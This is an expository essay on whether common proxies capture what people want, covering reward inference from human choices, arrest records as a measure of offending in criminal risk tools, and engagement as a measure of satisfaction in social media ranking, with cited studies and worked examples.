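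Defenders of learning from people reply that the theory need not be perfect. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that treating a short-sighted person as merely error-prone led to very poor estimates of what the person wanted. But in many cases it was enough to know that the person was short-sighted, even if the assumed degree was wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) adds that some mistakes about which options a person had do much more harm than others. If a shopper buys peanuts because the shop has run out of everything else, the purchase reveals little about their tastes. The worst kind of mistake leads a robot towards the opposite of what the person wants, but most are less harmful, so developers could deliberately err in the safer directions.

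Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give this reply a mathematical form. They first prove that a tiny error in the model of human choice can ruin the inferred reward, if an adversary designs the error to fit the data. They then prove that under a further condition this cannot happen:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between the assumed model and the person's actual behaviour

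Here the constant c is larger when choices carry more information about the reward. Halving the gap halves the largest possible error. The condition is roughly that making an option more valuable never leads a person to abandon it. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. Hong and colleagues found exceptions even in a simple navigation task, but the condition held for many of the biases they simulated. In their tests with human players of a computer game, small errors in the model did little harm.

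This is a good reason to improve models of choice instead of abandoning them. But the proof assumes that only one reward fits the person's behaviour once the correct model of choice is known, and it doesn't show how to find that model. The gap in the formula is the difference between the assumed model and the way a person really turns wants into choices, which nobody can measure without knowing what the person wants. Knox and colleagues could compare their two theories because they had set the van's pay-offs themselves, but a company that collects ratings of chatbot answers has no known pay-offs to check its scores against.

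## Does arrest measure offending?

Courts have a similar problem, since nobody has a true list of offenders to compare with arrest records. Criminologists have argued about arrest statistics for more than sixty years and have found partial substitutes for such a list, including surveys that ask people whether they have been robbed or whether they use drugs. The results differ so much between drug offences, robbery and rape that the question has no single answer.

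The American argument is mostly about race. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Crime and Criminal Justice* (Sampson and Lauritsen, 1997) reports that Black people made up 12% of the US population in the early 1990s but 31% of all arrests and 62% of arrests for robbery. *Differential involvement* is the theory that a group is arrested more because its members commit more offences. *Differential selection* is the theory that it is arrested more because the police are more likely to arrest its members for the same conduct. As with districts A and B, arrest counts alone can't distinguish the two theories, and both may be partly true. Differential involvement doesn't imply that the difference in offending is innate. Sampson and Lauritsen attribute racial differences in violence partly to social forces that concentrate Black Americans in poor neighbourhoods.

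The criminologist Michael Hindelang defended the involvement theory for violent crime. Conflict theorists favour the selection theory, because they think police expect poor Black people to commit more crime and so watch and arrest them more. Some researchers' views depend on the crime. Alfred Blumstein regarded arrests for violence as an almost unbiased guide to who commits it, but attributed the racial gap in drug arrests largely to enforcement.

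### Rates as a product of the police

In *A Note on the Uses of Official Statistics*, Kitsuse and Cicourel (1963) argued that sociologists should study how police and other agencies define, classify and process people, because this work produces official rates of deviance. They saw a rate as a description of the organisation that compiles it rather than a flawed count of deviant acts, so they did not treat the difference between recorded and actual deviance as an error to correct. If they are right, a model trained on arrests predicts how a police department will behave.

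Wheeler (1967), in *Criminal Statistics*, gave a milder version of this idea, arguing that a crime rate depends on offenders, the citizens who report them and the police, so researchers need data on all three. One researcher, for example, wanted to attribute Los Angeles's high rate of recorded offences to an unusually efficient police force rather than unusually lawless residents. In Philadelphia, officers deciding whether to arrest a juvenile considered the child's family and the complainant's attitude.

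Wheeler conceded that the law defines burglary much more precisely than doctors define psychosis. But juvenile delinquency at the time could include truancy or disobeying one's parents. Whether a disobedient child was a delinquent depended largely on whether an adult chose to treat the child as one, so there may have been no separate fact for the statistics to measure. By contrast, someone robbed at knifepoint knows it happened, whatever the police do. Kitsuse and Cicourel's view therefore seems more plausible for vaguely defined offences than for robbery.

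### Asking victims and offenders

Victims of robbery usually see the robber, so they can describe offenders whom the police never catch. Hindelang (1978) compared national arrest statistics with a survey in which victims gave the race of the person who had robbed, raped or assaulted them. In both sources, 62% of robbers in 1974 were Black. If the police had been more likely to catch Black robbers than others, the share would have been higher in the arrest statistics. Hindelang found some evidence that Black offenders were more likely to be arrested for rape and assault, but concluded that different rates of offending explained most of the racial difference in arrests for all three crimes. He thought the traditional warnings against using arrest data to study these crimes might be too cautious.

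The two sources matched slightly less well in 1992, when Black offenders made up 56% of robbers in the survey and 61% of robbery arrests. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Black robbers were about 1.2 times as likely to be arrested as other robbers (61/56 divided by 39/44). Sampson and Lauritsen hesitate to conclude this because the survey figure covers only people who robbed alone. If Black robbers had become more likely to work in groups, the survey would have missed more of them.

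Victims may also be wrong about an offender's race. Hindelang (1981) returned to the victim surveys in *Variations in Sex-Race-Age-Specific Incidence Rates of Offending*, and Sampson and Lauritsen report that rape victims' descriptions of race agreed with police records in more than 96% of cases. But police often use the victim's description to decide whom to arrest, so this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Victim surveys are also little help with burglary, since few victims see the burglar. And because the surveys count incidents, they don't distinguish ten robberies by one man from one robbery each by ten men. This matters for a court, which needs to know the risk a particular person poses.

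Many studies in the 1960s and 1970s that asked teenagers about their own behaviour found little or no racial difference, which seemed to support selection. Hindelang and two colleagues replied that the questions mostly covered minor misconduct. They also checked the answers against police records and found that Black males had left out 33% of their recorded offences and 57% of the serious ones, more than any other group. But this check assumes that the police records are correct, so a teenager who truthfully denied a false accusation would be counted as leaving out an offence.

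Later researchers asked better questions, and found that Black teenagers did report more serious and frequent offending, though the difference was smaller than in arrest statistics. Sampson and Lauritsen conclude that racial differences in violent offending are real. The evidence supports this conclusion, but it is also consistent with some selection by the police.

Some research on involvement in crime cannot show whether arrest measures offending, because it uses arrests to measure involvement. Langan (1985) describes a study of this kind, in which Blumstein tested whether involvement or discrimination explained the racial make-up of American prisons. Because he relied on arrests, the study could detect discrimination by courts but not by police.

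### Drugs and speeding

Drug use rarely has a victim who calls the police, so arrests depend heavily on where officers look. From 1965 to the early 1980s, Black Americans were about twice as likely as white Americans to be arrested for a drug offence. The federal government then began its "war on drugs", and by the end of the 1980s Black Americans were more than five times as likely to be arrested. Over the same period, national surveys showed drug use falling among both groups. Sampson and Lauritsen conclude that the change reflects which drugs and dealers the government chose to target.

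Those surveys measured drug use, but many arrests are for selling. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, by Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel, cites a study of drug sellers in Seattle that used surveys and direct observation to estimate how many were Black and how many were white. Police were more likely to arrest the Black sellers because they concentrated officers in certain parts of the city. Another study measured speeding from how drivers' mobile phones moved. Some neighbourhoods had more speeding tickets than others even after the researchers accounted for how much people sped there.

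In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) examined how drug records like these would affect policing software. They used an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, they gave it records of drug crime in Oakland, California, from 2010 and had it forecast drug crime for every day of 2011. They then estimated where drug users lived by combining a national drug use survey with data on the city's population. The Markup (2021) reports that the algorithm would have disproportionately sent police to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although people of all races used drugs at similar rates.

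One objection to estimating drug offences from where people live is that they may not commit them near home. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* answers that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than selling to happen near home. This makes the estimate reasonable, but it still relies on where people live.

Lum and Isaac also simulated what would happen if police found more crime in the places where the algorithm sent them. The algorithm recommended those places more and more often. HRDAG points out that this would happen even if the original records had been representative.

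Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal amounts of crime, but the records start with 11 incidents in one and 10 in the other. Each day, the software sends the only patrol to the neighbourhood with more recorded incidents, and the patrol finds one more. After 100 days, the first neighbourhood has 111 recorded incidents and the second still has 10. If residents of each neighbourhood also report one incident every other day, the totals are 161 and 60. These totals are less misleading, but the first neighbourhood still appears to have more than two and a half times as much crime.

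*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves that such loops occur in a mathematical model. Reports from residents weaken the loop but can't remove it. The paper also shows how to change the software's inputs so that it learns the true crime rates. In the example above, one could divide the number of incidents the patrol finds in each neighbourhood by the number of days it spends there, as long as it visits both.

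PredPol's founders published their own study of Los Angeles data two years after Lum and Isaac's. The Markup reports that the overall arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether PredPol's software or human analysts predicted the hot spots. This is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, but comparing the two can't show whether either sent police to the places where crime happens.

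### Violent crime and the place where it happens

People who defend arrest as a measure of violence, such as Skeem and Lowenkamp, rely on the argument that police have little discretion over serious crimes. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, examines this argument using records that police in 16 US states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. It calculates how often police made an arrest in about 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white.

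| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

The racial gap in arrest rates is small for murder and rape, but police arrested white robbers almost twice as often as Black robbers. Most critics of risk tools would expect police to arrest Black robbers more often.

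Much of the gap comes from where the offences happened. In Memphis, Tennessee, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders.

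If police everywhere else in Tennessee arrested offenders at Nashville's rate, regardless of race, police statewide would still arrest about 40% of Black offenders (0.51 × 26% + 0.49 × 54%) and 53% of white offenders (0.05 × 26% + 0.95 × 54%). That gap of 13 percentage points would exist even if police treated Black and white people in the same place alike. The actual gap in Tennessee was 20 points. Detroit has a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

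Place doesn't fully explain the racial difference in arrest rates, which were generally somewhat higher for white offenders even within individual police departments. Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible reasons why departments that deal with more Black offenders make fewer arrests. Police may put less effort into investigating crimes against Black victims, which are usually committed by Black offenders, or residents who distrust the police, often because of how officers have treated them, may be less willing to help an investigation. The records contain too little about cooperation to decide between these explanations. A shortage of officers is probably not the reason, because these departments had about as many officers per incident as others.

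These robbery figures seem to contradict Hindelang's because the two studies differ on who committed the robberies. In the FBI records, Black offenders committed 76% of the robberies, and police arrested 19% of them, compared with 36% of the white robbers. Black people therefore made up about 63% of those arrested, almost exactly the share that Hindelang found in 1974. But in his survey of victims, Black offenders committed only 62% of the robberies. The comparison is rough, since the studies cover different decades and places. Still, victims don't report every robbery, and if they were more likely to report Black robbers, the police records would exaggerate the Black share, and it would look as if police were letting more Black robbers go.

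### Why the effect of race changes sign

Fogliato and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate how the offender's race was related to the chance of arrest when the weapon, injury, victim, police department and other details of the incident were the same. For robbery, the odds of arrest were about 1.27 times as high for white offenders as for Black offenders (a coefficient of 0.24). The coefficients were close to zero for assault and not statistically significant for rape and murder.

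These figures are harder to interpret because the effect of race varied with the kind of incident. The researchers tested for this by repeating the analysis with more weight on some kinds of incident than others. White offenders were typically more likely to be arrested than Black offenders when the victim was white. When the victim was Black, this difference was smaller, and it was reversed for rape and simple assault.

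A single coefficient for the offender's race can't describe an effect that changes with the victim's race. Suppose that being white raises an offender's chance of arrest by 4 percentage points when the victim is white, and lowers it by 4 points when the victim is Black. The average effect is +2 points if three-quarters of the victims in a sample are white, and −2 points if three-quarters are Black. Two researchers could study the same police officers and reach opposite conclusions because their samples had different mixes of victims.

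An earlier study that Fogliato and colleagues discuss used FBI records that included crimes with several offenders. It found that police were less likely to make an arrest when the offender was Black, but when Black and white people had committed a crime together, the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. The second comparison is better evidence about selection because the place, the victim and the police department are the same for people who commit a crime together, although they may play different parts in it.

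The FBI records also leave out unreported crimes, so the true arrest rates are probably lower. Some departments may not have submitted cases that ended without an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look too high. The records list most Hispanic people as white, and they don't show which arrests were wrongful.

### The error can run either way

A tool trained on drug arrests will probably overstate Black people's risk of offending relative to white people's. If Fogliato and colleagues' figures are right, a tool trained on statewide robbery arrests may understate it. Many commercial tools predict any new arrest, so both errors may affect the same score. Critics who assume that arrest data always make Black defendants look more dangerous are also relying on an empirical theory, which they should test for each type of offence.

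Someone in Memphis would have to commit about twice as many assaults as someone in Nashville to have the same expected number of arrests. Such differences in detection distort comparisons between cities but not rankings within a city, so a tool that predicts robbery or assault is easier to defend if courts use it only in Memphis than if it also compares defendants from Memphis with those from Nashville.

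The type of offence may affect the chance of arrest even more than race does. Averaged across the states, police made an arrest in 63% of aggravated assaults but only 29% of rapes. If one man has a 10% chance of committing an aggravated assault and another has the same chance of committing a rape, their chances of arrest are about 6% and 3%. A tool that predicts violent arrests would rate the second man about half as dangerous as the first, whatever his race. Fogliato and colleagues warn that such tools could severely underestimate the risk posed by sex offenders.

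### How much the bias changes scores

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, by Miri Zilka and colleagues, estimates how unequal detection affects scores from risk tools in current use. The researchers used the arrest records of 10,000 people in Harris County, Texas, to calculate the scores those people would get. Two of the scores came from the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial. The others came from Virginia's pretrial tool and a British tool that predicts reconviction.

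They first compared Black and white people of the same sex and similar age with similar arrest records. They then used national surveys to estimate how many offences each group had committed without being arrested. They distributed these extra offences at random, but weighted towards people with more arrests, and compared people again by estimated total offences.

| Score | Gap when arrests are similar | Gap when estimated offences are similar |
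|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| British reconviction tool | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia pretrial tool | 2.8 | 10.7 |

Each number is how much higher Black people scored, in percentage points of the tool's full range. If two men have each committed ten offences, but the police caught one four times and the other twice, the tools will give the first man a higher score. Comparing people with similar arrest records hides this, because it matches the first man with someone who has committed more offences.

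The estimates depend on several assumptions. Zilka and colleagues had to apply national arrest rates to one county, and they had no data on how undetected offences are spread among people with different arrest records. When they varied their assumptions about that spread, the gaps between Black and white people changed little, but the results for Hispanic people were unstable. They also tested what would happen if the police arrested an even larger share of Black offenders than the surveys suggest, but not a smaller share, because they wanted to illustrate the possible harm. The evidence from Memphis and Detroit suggests that the share could plausibly be smaller for assault.

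The comparison also concerns past offences, whereas a judge wants to know about future ones. Two people with the same number of past offences may not be equally likely to offend again. The study is therefore good evidence that unequal detection can hide a large gap in scores, but weaker evidence of how large the gap is in any particular court.

### When more data makes a tool worse

Adding people's place of residence to a model's inputs can improve its forecasts of arrest but worsen its forecasts of offending, as in the stylised case from Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel. This happens because the same arrest record can indicate different levels of offending in different places.

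Suppose two men each have four past arrests. The police catch 40% of offences where the first man lives and 20% where the second lives, so the first man probably committed about 10 offences and the second about 20. Because luck affects any arrest record, estimates of their future offending should be closer to the average, perhaps 12 and 16 offences over a similar period. The police would then arrest the first man about 4.8 times (40% of 12) and the second about 3.2 times (20% of 16). A model given their past arrests and where they live would correctly predict more arrests for the first man, although he is likely to commit fewer offences. A model given only their past arrests would give them the same score, which is closer to the truth about their offending.

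Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Roughly, adding an input makes predictions of offending worse if, among people who are otherwise alike, higher values of the input go with more arrests but less offending. A developer can use arrest records to check the first condition but not the second. If people in heavily policed areas offend much more than others, adding neighbourhood as an input will improve the predictions.

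They also tested the idea on records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county, simulating future offences because nobody had recorded the real ones. Leaving out location helped when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests. It hurt when they assumed that these people were sufficiently more likely to offend. The same approach worked for illness, where they had better data. In a dataset modelled on the hospital records from the study of medical bills, a model trained to predict costs found more of the patients who later had several chronic diseases when it was not given past costs and demographic details.

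*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) proposes keeping neighbourhood in the model and explicitly modelling how it affects arrests. In a simulated example of crime and policing, this predicted offending better than leaving neighbourhood out. But the method needs good prior estimates of how neighbourhood affects offending and how offending leads to arrest, and criminologists dispute both. Without such estimates, a developer can still use the method to see how much the scores depend on the assumptions made about these relationships.

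Criminologists have studied racial differences in arrest much more than how those differences affect risk tools. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, reviewed both subjects and found little research that tried to measure how much bias arrest records create in the tools' scores. Most tests of the tools treat arrests as an unbiased measure of crime. This omission is serious because over 60% of Americans live in places that use risk tools for pretrial decisions, according to a 2019 estimate cited by Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*.

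### Data that would settle the dispute

Different offences need different evidence, because they come to the attention of the police in different ways.

| Offence | Data that would help most | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Drug use | Confidential local surveys linked to arrest records, with drug tests for some participants | People may lie or refuse to take part |
| Drug selling | Direct observation across a whole city | Sellers who work indoors are hard to observe |
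| Speeding | Phone or camera data linked to tickets | The driver may not be the owner of the car or phone |
| Robbery and assault | Victim surveys large enough for individual cities, including crimes by groups | Victims may misjudge or forget who attacked them |
| Rape | Confidential surveys that follow each case from the victim's report to an arrest | Many victims tell neither the police nor an interviewer |
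| Burglary | DNA or fingerprints from a random sample of burglaries | Databases mostly identify people whom the police have already arrested |
| Murder | Fresh investigation of a random sample of unsolved cases | Some cases will remain unsolved |

Evidence on speeding is the easiest to collect because a phone records a car's speed whether or not police are watching. Evidence on burglary may be the hardest, because DNA searches look for matches among people who have already been arrested. If police have arrested more people from one neighbourhood, a search will find more burglars from there, so the check could repeat the bias it was meant to detect.

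Even a perfect survey of victims would show only which groups commit a type of crime, but courts use risk tools to compare individuals. Zilka and colleagues call for studies that follow many adults for years and record their offences as well as their arrests. Researchers would have to persuade people to admit to serious crimes and then check whether some groups were more honest than others. They would also need to do this in several places, because even within Tennessee, police in Memphis and Nashville make arrests for simple assault at rates that differ by a factor of two.

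## Does engagement measure satisfaction?

A social media company can simply ask users whether they were glad to see a post. Most large platforms still rank posts mainly by *engagement*, meaning user actions such as clicking, liking, replying or watching to the end. These platforms assume that people who do these things want more posts of the same kind.

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for the idea that people's choices show what they prefer. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through their purchases, without guessing what went on in their heads. If a shopper buys apples when she could have afforded pears, she shows that she prefers the apples. Economists can test this by checking that she doesn't buy the pears on another day when she could have afforded the apples. The test concerns only whether her choices are consistent. A platform that ranks by engagement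 relies on two stronger assumptions: that a click is a considered choice, like a purchase, and that people are better off with more of what they click on.

### How predicted replies become a score

In March 2023 Twitter, which became X later that year, published the formula it used to rank tweets. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* For each user and tweet, a model predicts the probability of several actions. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the tweets with the highest totals near the top. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) lists three of the published weights, which give

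score = 13.5 × P(reply) + 1.0 × P(retweet) + 0.5 × P(like) + other terms

One of the other terms is a heavy penalty for tweets that the user is likely to reject, for instance by clicking "not interested".

Leaving those terms out, suppose a friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a retweet and a 1% chance of a reply. Its score is 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.135, or about 0.26. An insult aimed at a politician the user supports has a 4% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a retweet and a 4% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.54 = 0.58. The insult ranks above the photo, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo.

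Replies are rare, and a rare action needs a large weight to have much effect on the total, so Twitter didn't necessarily consider a reply 27 times as good as a like. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial guide to X's more recent ranking code, explains this and gives newer weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a link and −234 for reporting the post. X also adds 15 to the reply weight when the author and the user follow each other. On likes and replies alone, the insult still beats the photo under the newer weights, by 0.22 to 0.15. With the bonus for mutual followers, the photo scores 0.30 and comes first. The user's predicted behaviour is the same in both cases, so the order depends on how much the company values a reply to a friend.

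Companies would like to choose the weights that maximise *retention*, the number of users who keep coming back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people, most of them from seven large platforms, who agreed that this is a hard statistical problem with no standard solution. A company can test only a few combinations of weights in long experiments. If it relies on ordinary usage data instead, it may confuse the effect of the posts with differences between the users.

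### When longer sessions mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who notices an empty bowl of crisps and refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or ate them without thinking and hoped someone would take them away.

They model a user as two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. It gains v from each post while it is still interested, and gives up W, the value of doing something else with the time. After each post there is a probability q that it still wants more. Once it has had enough, it would like to leave, but with probability p the latest post appeals to the impulsive self, which goes straight on to the next one. This gives

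average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the posts the user wants on reflection, and the second part covers the posts they look at because they can't stop. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| What the posts are like | q | p | Average session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 0.8 | 0 | 5 posts | 5 |
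| Interesting for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 posts | 9 |
| Harder to stop reading | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 posts | 1 |
| Harder still to stop reading | 0.8 | 0.9 | None | 0, because the user stays away |

A company that measures only session length can't tell whether its posts have become more interesting or just harder to stop reading, because either change lengthens sessions from five posts to nine. If the company keeps making posts harder to stop reading, sessions peak at ten posts, when the user's benefit has fallen to zero. Past that point the user quits altogether, despite having looked like one of the company's keenest users.

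Some posts are both harder to put down and more enjoyable. If the value of a post rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1, the benefit peaks at about 6.5, when sessions last about six posts. A company that maximises session length would keep raising p until sessions reached about 14.5 posts and the benefit fell to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants its users to be happy, so the mistake comes from the company's theory of behaviour and not from greed.

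In this model, returning to the app is better evidence of benefit than staying on it, because the reflective self decides whether to return. But it is crude evidence, since a user who gains 1 from each visit and a user who gains 9 both return. Real people may also open an app out of habit.

Other choices on platforms can also be hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal document from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, about a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When the setting was off by default, 0.72% of users turned it on, but when it was on by default, 35% left it on. Roughly a third of users therefore seem to accept either default, so their behaviour is weak evidence of which they prefer.

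### Asking users about their feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tests whether engagement and preference diverge on Twitter. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

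The table compares the ranked tweets with the latest ones. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers varied among the latest tweets.

| Participants' answers | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Author's hostility towards a political out-group (people on the other side) | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
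| Reader's view of their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. But participants preferred the ranked tweets only very slightly overall, and they liked the ranked political tweets less than the latest ones. Engagement therefore seems to be a weak guide to stated preference in general and a misleading one for political tweets.

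The study tested Twitter's actual feed, though, rather than one ranked purely by engagement. Narayanan notes that the code Twitter published the next month also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, which does not reflect any theory of satisfaction. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues did check the judgements about authors' emotions and hostility by having GPT-4, a language model, answer the same questions, and the results were similar.

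Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked people about their values instead of their opinions of individual posts. In September and October 2024, they collected the feeds of 715 American X users, who also reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and protecting nature. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers calculated how closely the ranking of values in a feed matched the person's own ranking, on a scale from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order).

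Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30). But the values that X's algorithm amplified when it chose among those posts were slightly opposed to the users' own (−0.15). To find out why, the researchers examined what users did over the next 24 hours.

| Match with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
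| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The table shows that people's likes and reposts fit their values fairly well, so revealed preference works tolerably for those actions. It fails for replies, probably because people often reply to argue. X gives replies a lot of weight, so a Democrat who argues with conservative posts may receive more of them and argue with those too. The table doesn't support the broader claim in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article about the study, that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

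Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested this explanation with an experiment. Their data on behaviour cover 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of those actions (about 65) were replies. The result for Republicans is also fragile, because in a second study the amplified values matched Republicans' own very slightly (0.04), while the mismatch for Democrats remained (−0.20).

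Users can also be satisfied with posts that don't match their values. Someone who cares most about tradition may still enjoy posts about mountaineering. When asked which values they thought the algorithm amplified, users gave answers that matched their own values slightly, so they seem not to have noticed most of the mismatch.

### What the platforms found

The companies have run much longer experiments than outside researchers can. At the workshop, several reported keeping some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years. These users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it, the companies said. Some of the results are public. Over three months in 2020, users on such feeds spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. In a Twitter experiment that began in 2016, they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. Twitter also reported, in a post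 on the blog of the machine-learning tool TensorFlow (2019), that surveyed users were more satisfied when it showed the best tweets first.

Defenders of engagement can argue that retention reflects repeated choices, made after people have had plenty of time to regret their last visit. That is a reasonable answer to the story about crisps, because a guest who felt ill afterwards might not come to the next party. But people also stay on a platform because their friends are there, and they may return to a feed they dislike to avoid losing touch.

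The companies' evidence also suggests that optimizing for engagement alone isn't the best way to keep users. Facebook removed some penalties for low-quality posts, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time fell by 0.5% in three weeks, then recovered and rose above that of a comparison group within three months. Both companies would have drawn the wrong conclusion from a typical test of a new feature, which lasts a week or two.

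Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they tell the company afterwards that they don't like them.

Surveys seem to help with retention as well. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used models that predict how a user would answer a question about a post, such as whether it was worth their time. Several reported that at least one of these models was associated with long-term retention. But Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this, and the participants worked for the companies that hold the private evidence. The predictions are also rough, with one platform reporting a typical correlation of only 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

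Changes in ranking rarely have much effect on how people feel about a platform, let alone about their lives. When Facebook began to favour posts it expected to start conversations, the number of users who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no effect on well-being. Even large changes in ranking usually move measures such as well-being and political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

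These small average effects fit poorly with critics' view that engagement ranking makes people miserable. They also fit poorly with the companies' view that engagement measures satisfaction well, because changes that greatly affect engagement should then affect satisfaction too. But small averages are hard to interpret. An average change of 1% could come from a 10% change for a tenth of users, such as people with eating disorders who see a lot of dieting videos. The experiments also change what only a few users see, while creators keep posting for everyone else, so they miss any effect of ranking on what people post.

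### What survey answers assume

Asking people what they want also relies on the theory that a considered answer is closer to a person's true preference than an impulsive action. Kleinberg and colleagues build this theory into their model by counting only the reflective self's gains as benefits. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more, partly because people may give the answers they think a researcher wants. A tired nurse might watch an hour of silly videos, enjoy them, and then say in a survey that she would rather see documentaries. As with the gambler who may or may not want to stop, the data can't show whether her behaviour or her answer is the better guide to what she wants.

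*Satisfaction* can also mean more than one thing. An experiment in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more, but the second kind left them feeling better off and more willing to pay for the service and use it again. Choices in this experiment were therefore a fairly good measure of satisfaction in the sense of enjoyment, but not in the sense of feeling that the time was well spent.

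The wording of a question matters too. Workshop participants had often found large differences between the answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the second question because the answers agreed with its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey partly confirmed a judgement that the company had already made. (Chatbot developers who train on users' approval ratings also have to decide what to ask.)

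Milli and colleagues approximated a feed based on stated preferences by taking the 20 or so tweets that each participant had judged and picking the ten that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's selection. However, almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in Twitter's selection, so people apparently object to hostility mainly when it targets their own side.

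This might be due to the small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. Participants might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if there had been more of them. But the result conflicts with the idea that prejudice is impulsive and that reflection removes it. In an earlier study of Facebook, Amanda Agan and colleagues had found that ranking by stated preference showed people fewer posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. People may favour their own political side more deliberately than they favour their own racial or religious group.

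Milli and colleagues largely avoided this problem by breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which reduced hostility without giving people more from their own side. That seems a good change, but the users hadn't asked for it. Whoever adds such a rule is judging that less hostility is worth having whether or not users want it, and a survey of individual tastes can't settle that judgement.

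Asking people about their values instead of about posts has the same weakness. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments with 141 and 250 people who chose how much weight a feed should give to different values. The resulting feeds matched their values and differed substantially from their engagement-ranked feeds. Epstein, whose team built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds this way, concedes that such feeds could do little more than echo people's tastes.

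### An experiment that could separate the theories

The existing studies either ask people about posts at one moment or follow their behaviour without a good measure of benefit. A better experiment would keep asking people about posts while following their behaviour for at least two years, because Facebook's result reversed at some point between one month and two years.

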